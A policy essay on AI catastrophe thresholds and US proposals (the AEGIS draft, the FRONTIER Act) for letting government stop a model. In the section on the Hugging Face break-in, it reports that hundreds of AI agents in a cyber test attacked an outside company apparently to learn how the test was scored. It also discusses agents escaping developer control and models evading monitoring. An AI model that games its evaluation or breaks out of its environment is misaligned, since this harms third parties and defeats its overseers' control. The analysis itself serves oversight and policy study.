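Subtracting one median from another is only a rough method, but the difference between the rows is large. For disease and nuclear war, someone who puts the chance of non-recovery at 10 percent should worry more about survivable disasters than about extinction, but for AI they should worry more about extinction. Beckstead expected this. He calls AI the most debatable case, because extinction by a powerful AI with the wrong goals might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe, such as a war fought with the help of AI. For the opposing view, he quotes Luke Muehlhauser,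 who argued that a superintelligent machine, unlike a virus, could seek out survivors.

If humanity has a 10 percent chance of not recovering from a disaster it survives, the superforecasters' figures imply that survivable disasters make up about a third of even AI's long-term threat. A funder that cares only about humanity's distant future could reasonably spend most of its AI budget on preventing a takeover, but it would have no good reason to ignore AI-assisted epidemics.

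One objection is that a survivable catastrophe could lead people to prepare for a worse one. Beckstead replies that such lessons tend to be narrow. The 1918 influenza encouraged preparations for pandemics but not for nuclear weapons. His reply is convincing for catastrophes with hundreds of millions of deaths, because a warning would not justify so many deaths. It is less convincing for an attack with 60 casualties, which might lead governments to act before a larger one.

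### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

If preventing catastrophes is worth the money for people alive today, a government needn't decide how much distant generations matter. This is the position of Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, who set a very high threshold of 5 billion deaths. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give:

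1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 percent in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade

They propose measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 lives in expectation, given 330 million Americans who each have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive.

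These choices are cautious, and the calculation leaves out foreigners and every catastrophe with fewer than 5 billion deaths. But the probabilities can be disputed. Ord's 10 percent for AI is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, which need not involve mass deaths, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a chance of at least 5 billion deaths.

The assumed 0.1-point reduction is also impossible if the initial risk is smaller than that. The tournament's superforecasters put the total chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.85 percent, and of extinction at 0.01 percent. A power law through those two points gives a chance of about 0.025 percent for 5 billion deaths. At $7 million per life, eliminating that risk would be worth about $320 billion even without discounting, so the whole programme would fail the test at Shulman and Thornley's threshold.

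They have a good answer for the largest part of the programme. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth:

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

That is more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. The argument holds at a threshold of about a million deaths and doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

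Pandemic measures make up about 94 percent of the itemized cost of $320 billion. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, or 3 percent, although AI is the largest of the three risks on the paper's figures. Both can be true because a large risk can be cheap to work on when few people have tried. By the paper's cautious method, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of 5 billion deaths over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is larger than superforecasters' entire estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 but less than a tenth of AI experts' estimate, so the two groups would disagree about whether it is achievable.

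*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) also finds large benefits from prevention, but its main model gives future lives the same weight as present ones and covers up to a million years. Its literature review includes an objection to both approaches. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argue that expected values are a poor guide to catastrophic climate change because the tipping points are so uncertain. This doubt about using expected values applies at least as strongly to AI.

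Shulman and Thornley accept that some priorities would change for a government that cared mainly about humanity's survival. It would spend less on preventing nuclear war, which they think is fairly likely but unlikely to be existential, and more on risks from AI and engineered pandemics. It would also build refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to fund them. But if Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

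### Do the same measures serve every threshold?

A threshold matters less if the same precautions work on both sides of it. Whether they do depends mostly on the stage at which they act. Shulman and Thornley divide the risk from engineered pathogens into two stages:

chance of an existential catastrophe = (chance that a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people) × (chance that it then causes one)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an outbreak starts and a 10 percent chance that an outbreak, once started, becomes a catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research halves the first chance, and a network that tests waterways and sewage for unusual genetic material halves the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk to 0.5 percent, so they are equally good for someone who cares only about the worst outcome. But only safer research also halves the number of outbreaks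 that infect a thousand people and then die out.

The table applies this reasoning to measures against AI-related dangers. It shows how each measure works, not the results of trials.

| Measure | Helps with events of about 50 deaths? | Helps with events above 100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing models so that they refuse to help with weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes | Yes |
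| Screening orders for synthetic DNA and licensing laboratory equipment | Yes, for biological attacks | Yes |
| Detecting and stopping AI agents that escape their developer's control | Yes, if the escape harms people directly | Yes |
| Stocking nerve-agent antidotes and training ambulance crews | Yes | Hardly |
| Keeping paper records and spare systems in hospitals in case of cyberattack | Yes | Hardly |
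| Testing sewage for new pathogens and preparing vaccines | Only if the disease spreads slowly | Yes |
| Keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Building refuges and large food stores | No | Yes |

Measures that prevent an attack from starting mostly work at both thresholds, because an attacker needs the same ingredients whether the attack later kills 50 people or 100 million. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends screening every order of synthetic DNA or RNA longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up a genetic sequence, and verifying the customer's identity. Suppliers can do both without predicting how far a resulting disease would spread. The center also recommends a central system to detect when someone splits an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers.

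Measures that limit the damage afterwards are more specific to the size of the disaster, so here the threshold does change what a government should buy. An antidote can save people in a theatre, but there will never be enough ambulances for a disaster with 100 million victims. Refuges are useless after a subway attack, and a law that covers only single incidents with 50 casualties gives no guidance on stockpiling food.

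Companies must also divide their staff between preventive measures. Suppose an AI company can afford to hire either a chemist, who would test whether a new model gives useful advice on nerve agents, or an engineer, who would test whether the model can evade monitoring. A company that counted only the incidents it was likely to prevent would hire the chemist. At a threshold of 50 casualties, that may be the better choice, because chemical attacks have happened and would probably happen more often if attackers had good advice. At 100 million deaths, the engineer is clearly better, because a chemical attack will almost never be that large, while an AI that nobody can switch off might be able to cause a disaster of that size.

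## Can a line in deaths tell anyone when to stop a model?

To turn the chemist's and the engineer's test results into a number of deaths, somebody has to guess how many people will misuse the new model, how many of them will succeed, how many people each of those will kill and how soon it will happen.

A company can leave those guesses rough if it is only deciding which dangers to plan for, but a government that wants to stop a model has to defend them before anyone has been hurt, perhaps in front of a judge.

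### What companies measure instead of deaths

Developers get around the problem with capability thresholds. They name a harm they want to prevent, choose an ability that could lead to it, and test new models for that ability. The table compares how four developers have done this for biological weapons. It gives the version date of each document that sets these thresholds, because companies revise them often.

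| Company and document | Harm it names | Number | What stands in for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "Severe harm" | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023 for the harm, 2025 for the ability) | Large-scale devastation | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon |
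| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Severe harm | None | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | "Catastrophic malicious use events" | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | The model answers at least 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests it ought to refuse |

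OpenAI's casualty figure is at least 40 times California's and still far below 100 million, but the size of the figure hardly affects the tests. OpenAI's testers would use the same methods to check whether a model can help a novice if "severe harm" meant 50 deaths or 50,000. Google DeepMind does not set a number, but it refers to expected harm, so somebody has to judge both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be.

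xAI's test measures a safeguard instead of an ability. A model that refuses 96 dangerous requests in 100 passes, however useful the other four answers are, and a determined attacker can keep asking.

Reaching a threshold usually leads to more safeguards rather than a halt. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before release when a model reaches its "High" level, and also during development when it reaches the next level, "Critical". Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Semafor reported.

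### Does the ability predict the harm?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the best test so far of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. Their tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the group with models (about 5 percent) completed the workflow, compared with five (7 percent) in the internet-only group.

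So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, though this too could have been chance. The researchers estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.6.

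Before the laboratory trial ended, Anthropic and OpenAI had each put extra safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The trial suggests they acted early, as a precaution is meant to. But a government that had gone to court to stop the same models would probably have lost if the judge had required proof that the models helped novices in the laboratory.

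Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do. Even a clear result would supply only one part of the calculation a regulator needs:

expected deaths from misuse = people who try × chance that each succeeds × average deaths per success

A laboratory trial can estimate the chance of success, but not how many people want to start an epidemic or how far their virus would spread.

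A company can act without finishing this calculation, as OpenAI did with a more recent model, Astra. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

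OpenAI, then, treated uncertainty as reason enough to take precautions. The proposals now before Congress would mostly require officials to be sure before they act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. There are no reports of injuries. In early November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, noted that none of the incidents leading labs had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

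The break-in therefore falls below every casualty threshold in AI law, although California's list of conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight. OpenAI could still have to report it as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the state laws, because nobody was hurt.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, uses the break-in to argue that the thresholds are too high. He writes that it would not trigger them because it caused no deaths and less than a billion dollars in damage, yet any reasonable person would agree that OpenAI should have to report it. He is right that the casualty threshold misses the break-in, but lowering it would not help, because even a rule that required only one injury would exclude an attack that injured nobody. A reporting rule has to specify the event itself, such as an agent getting out of its test environment and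 into someone else's computers.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the casualty figures in proposals for a power to stop a model concern anticipated harm, so nobody has to have died before the power is used. An official could argue that agents willing to attack a software company over a test score might attack a bank or a hospital next time. An attack could also plausibly cause a billion dollars in damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion, by the U.S. government's estimate. OpenAI could answer that it had repaired the test environment and that the agents had never targeted a hospital. The judge would then have to decide how likely a second, much worse attack was, with almost no evidence besides the July attack.

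### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the AEGIS Act, a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

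Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would examine each company and its models from time to time. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

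The list of causes is shorter than California's, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the press accounts are complete, a judge could not stop a model for helping an amateur make a nerve agent, even if the government expected an attack with thousands of casualties. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 1 would not change that.

#### What the critics said

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than current law does. According to Infobae, his main reason is that the judge would have to weigh only the harm a suspension would do to the developer, and not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model in use. American courts normally consider the harm to both sides and the public interest before they issue an emergency order. If Calvin has read the draft correctly, a company could cite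 billions in lost sales, and the judge could not weigh the danger to the public against them. He also objected that states could no longer order a suspension themselves.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, questioned whether the October draft met Anthropic's standard. In June the company had said a federal law should replace state laws only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's published framework. As The Decoder described it, that framework would let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose an "unacceptable risk". A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent, so the October draft's requirement of imminent risk is harder to meet than the test in the June proposal.

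Other critics thought the evidence would never reach a judge. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft had no standards or licenses for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He called the overall proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

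Mowshowitz agreed with the complaint about evaluators, because the government's only source of information inside a company might be someone the company had chosen. He objected most strongly to the order of events, since a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. He did welcome the draft's proposed power to halt a model that a company uses only internally, which he said would have had no chance of acceptance before the Hugging Face break-in.

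#### What Anthropic replied

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered on October 18 in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He wrote that the risk threshold came directly from California law, and that it would not free companies from liability or take away the government's other tools, such as export controls. He argued that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and people could abuse it. He added that the draft would require companies to report a model that breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, without specifying a minimum number of casualties.

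The last point answers part of Mowshowitz's complaint, because a duty like that would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The argument from California law is weaker, because legislators there chose the figure for planning and reporting, not for deciding when to stop a model. Liability can compensate victims of an attack and may encourage a company to be careful, but it can't stop a release due next week.

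Anthropic's best argument is the danger of abuse, which it had recently experienced itself. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, recalls that export controls then led it to cut off access to two of its models from June 12 until the end of the month. An official who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. The protection against this comes from the judge, who has to be independent and see the evidence. A threshold of 50 casualties adds little protection, because an official acting in bad faith could claim to expect more.

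Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible, though he didn't suggest another figure. He also wrote that the bar for blocking a model couldn't be so high that the government never used the power when needed. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down.

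### Fifty as a reason to report and as a reason to stop

Much of the dispute comes from using one figure for two purposes. In a law about planning and reporting, more than 50 casualties is a modest requirement, because a mistake results in little more than an unnecessary report.

The same figure is a demanding threshold for stopping a model, because an official has to predict the casualties before they happen and then justify the prediction. Other safety laws require much less. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a federal court halt work at once if conditions could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, even to a single worker under a badly built scaffold.

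Cimino compared the draft's court procedure with the law on workplace safety. Mowshowitz thought the comparison understated the danger from AI, because a workplace accident is an ordinary risk and losing control of a very powerful model might be permanent. He doesn't mention that closing a building site for a few days affects one employer and its workers, while suspending a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, software companies and millions of other users. That disruption is a reason to require a greater danger than one possible death before suspending a model. It doesn't settle whether the figure should be 5, 50 or 500, and any fixed figure would be the same for a model with a thousand users and a model with a billion.

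### Who can stop a model, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty figure as Anthropic's draft, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce act without asking a judge first. The table sets out the main differences between these two texts and a Senate proposal that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described before its text was public.

| | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft, as described in September |
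|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce | The federal government |
| Danger required | Foreseeable and imminent; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage; three listed causes | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk; the same figures; a longer list of causes | The government judges the model unsafe; no reported figure |
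| What can be stopped | Release and internal use | Development, release and internal use | Release |
| How the company can object | In the court case | Before the order, unless there is no time; then at a hearing; later in court | In federal court |

If the Secretary decides that a new model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets her issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, before her staff have completed a technical assessment. She normally has to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but she can skip this if the danger is too close and she explains why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

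The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. She must show the company the information she relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. If she does nothing more, the order lapses after 45 days at most, in the middle of April. To keep the model off the market, she has to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. She can renew the final order only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. One provisional and one final order could together stop the model until the middle of July.

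Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, these orders would also cover modified copies of the stopped model and any later model trained in substantial part on its output. Without that rule, a company could retrain the model slightly and release it under another name. But a company that had used the stopped model's output to train its next model could lose both.

The hearing is the weak point, because an officer the Secretary appoints can conduct it and the Secretary makes the final decision about her own order. With one exception, courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore keep its model offline for up to 45 days without persuading a judge. Anthropic's draft avoids this, but it would require the government to win its case while the danger continued. Congress could combine the two approaches with an order that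 takes effect immediately and expires within a week or so unless a judge extends it. Similarly, the workplace law lets a court issue an order without notice to the employer, but only for five days.

In most cases, the Senate proposal would instead give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty applies before anyone knows whether a danger is imminent. When Stan wrote, the three senators leading the talks, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should have to block a release.

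### Fifty people or "imminent"?

To see how much the number matters, suppose that a company's tests suggest a new model would raise an amateur's chance of making and releasing a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The security services think about 20 people a year will try. The extra successful attacks would then be:

20 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.18 a year

Suppose also that half of successful attacks harm more than 50 people, and that one in 1,000 harms more than 100 million. All these figures are invented. They give the following chances that the model leads to at least one extra attack above each threshold:

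| Threshold | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 casualty | 1.5% | 16% |
| More than 50 casualties | 0.7% | 9% |
| More than 100 million casualties | 0.0015% | 0.018% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to one only doubles the chance of a qualifying attack, while letting the government consider a whole year instead of a month raises it about twelvefold. For biological weapons, the requirement that harm be imminent therefore limits action far more than the requirement of 50 casualties. But if the threshold were 100 million deaths, the chance of a qualifying attack would be so small and so hard to estimate that a court would almost never accept it as grounds for an order. A researcher might still care about that chance more than anything else, because a 0.018 percent yearly chance of 100 million or more deaths means at least 18,000 expected deaths a year.

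The number matters more when agents have escaped. The danger at Hugging Face was plainly already present, so nobody could have denied that it was imminent. But the government would have had difficulty showing that the agents were about to cause a billion dollars in damage or hurt more than 50 people.

"Foreseeable" is usually easier to satisfy. In ordinary negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely, and a company that has tested whether a model helps with weapons can hardly claim that it had not considered that risk. Foreseeability would be hard to establish mainly for behavior nobody has seen before. Few people would have predicted in June that hundreds of agents would attack another company to learn how a test was scored, though similar behavior has been foreseeable since July.

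#### Two meanings of "imminent"

A risk can be imminent because the harm is about to happen or because the model that creates the risk is about to become available. If a company plans to release a model tomorrow that can guide an amateur through making a virus, the risk begins tomorrow, even though the first attack may be a year away.

The FRONTIER Act seems to allow the second meaning. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a model already on sale poses its risk now, no matter when an attack might come. Read literally, though, the definition makes almost every catastrophic risk from a released model imminent. A company would argue in court that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add a further requirement, and it might well win. Press reports on Anthropic's draft use "imminent" without defining it, so the same argument would arise there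 unless the full text makes the meaning clear.

The workplace safety law contains a better definition. It covers harm that could come immediately or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove the danger, so officials must judge whether they can safely wait for those procedures.

For AI, this definition would treat similar-looking cases differently. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model within hours of a warning, so the government often has time to use an ordinary procedure. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later order can recall it. The last chance to prevent the danger is just before publication, so the government ought to be able to call the danger imminent then, even if the first attack is years away. A stolen model raises the same problem, except that an order to the developer comes too late.

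### Stopping a model without forecasting deaths

The government has already stopped models without relying on a predicted number of deaths. In June, export controls interrupted two of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz calls this a terrible, ad hoc use of a power that the government needs. He also reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Companies have also paused work voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

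In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei sets out a different approach to legislation. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. His first four principles are risk assessments before training or internal use, compulsory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build its successor. His fifth is the closest to a rule for stopping. Under it, the government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

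This would put capability thresholds into law. An official would have to show that a model can do something on the list and that its safeguards are inadequate. Testers can investigate both before release, and the official would not have to guess how many people will attempt an attack next month. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei, summarizes another part of the plan as a power to block models for "unacceptable risk", subject to a defined administrative process. Anthropic's June framework uses the same phrase, without the "imminent" used in October. However, Amodei's essay is an outline, and a company asked to obey it would want to know which abilities are on the list and who can add to it.

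The waiting period requires even less proof. It would bar every new frontier model from helping to build the next one for two or three months, whatever the test results. This would delay companies whose models are harmless, but the government would not have to prove anything in an emergency. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day version.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better. A ban would also depend on a limit on what models can do, so people would still need a test for when a model had become too powerful to control.

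Congress may take up the question again soon. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so from January two of the three senators behind the Senate draft will be in the minority. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, require reports on more kinds of incident, and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The reported changes do not include a new casualty figure.

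The biology trial showed that a model can pass a written test of dangerous knowledge and still give a novice little help at a laboratory bench. If Congress replaced the casualty figure with a list of abilities and relied on written tests to measure them, the law would sometimes stop models that were not dangerous. Waiting for a laboratory trial would avoid some of those mistakes, but the one in 2025 took a summer, and its results appeared about six months later. Most companies would have released another model by then. A short stop order, like the 45-day one in the FRONTIER Act, would at least give testers time to find out whether the safeguards work before the government decides on a longer stop.
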